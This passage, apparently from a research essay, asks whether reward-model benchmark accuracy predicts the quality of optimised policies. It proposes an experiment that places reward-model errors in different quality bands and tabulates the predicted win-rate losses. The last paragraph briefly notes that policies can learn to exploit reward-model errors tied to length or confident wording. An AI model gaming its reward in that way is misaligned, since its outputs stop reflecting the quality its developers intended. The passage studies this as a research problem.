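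Developers have reported similar problems. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) found in repeated experiments that reward model benchmarks didn't accurately predict the performance of the resulting policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on Arena Hard. A 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept response length much more stable. Among newer benchmarks, however, *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate highly with both best-of-n and PPO results, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a higher correlation than other benchmarks for both methods.

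### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study from 2026 that measures accuracy separately for each size of quality gap and then compares it with policy results. An experiment to test this would use reward models that have the same overall accuracy but make errors on different kinds of pair, and would optimise a policy against each model at several strengths.

The researchers could start from a gold model and rearrange its scores among the responses to each prompt. This would keep the reward variance the same for the original policy, so differences in variance couldn't explain the results. They would need to record the quality percentile of both responses in a pair, because the pair's quality gap and average quality limit each other. Two responses with an average percentile of 95, for example, can't be more than 10 percentiles apart.

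The ideal-policy formula predicts what they should find. In each row below, the reward model ranks about 99% of random pairs correctly. The last three columns give the loss in win rate against the original policy, in percentage points. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. These are original calculations.

| Where the errors are | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties at every level (each 1% band of quality in reverse order) | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
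| Worst tenth in reverse order | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.03 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst 0.5% scored above everything else | 0.3 | 4.4 | 39 |

For best-of-n, the researchers could calculate the results directly from a large set of scored responses. For reinforcement learning, they would have to score each new response with the gold model, find its percentile among the original policy's responses and apply the same rearrangement. Adding the same random errors to every version would bring overall accuracy down to a realistic level, such as 75%. Each version would need several training runs, and the researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence as well as equal β.

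Errors in this first stage would depend only on quality, but real reward models also make errors related to features such as length and confident wording, which a policy can learn to exploit. A second stage could therefore train ordinary reward models on labels with errors tied to one such feature, with the errors in a different band for each model. The researchers would have to check where each trained model's errors fall, since a model that learns to favour length from near-ties may also do so on clear pairs. They should repeat the check on the policy's new responses as training continues, and have people judge a sample of the final responses.
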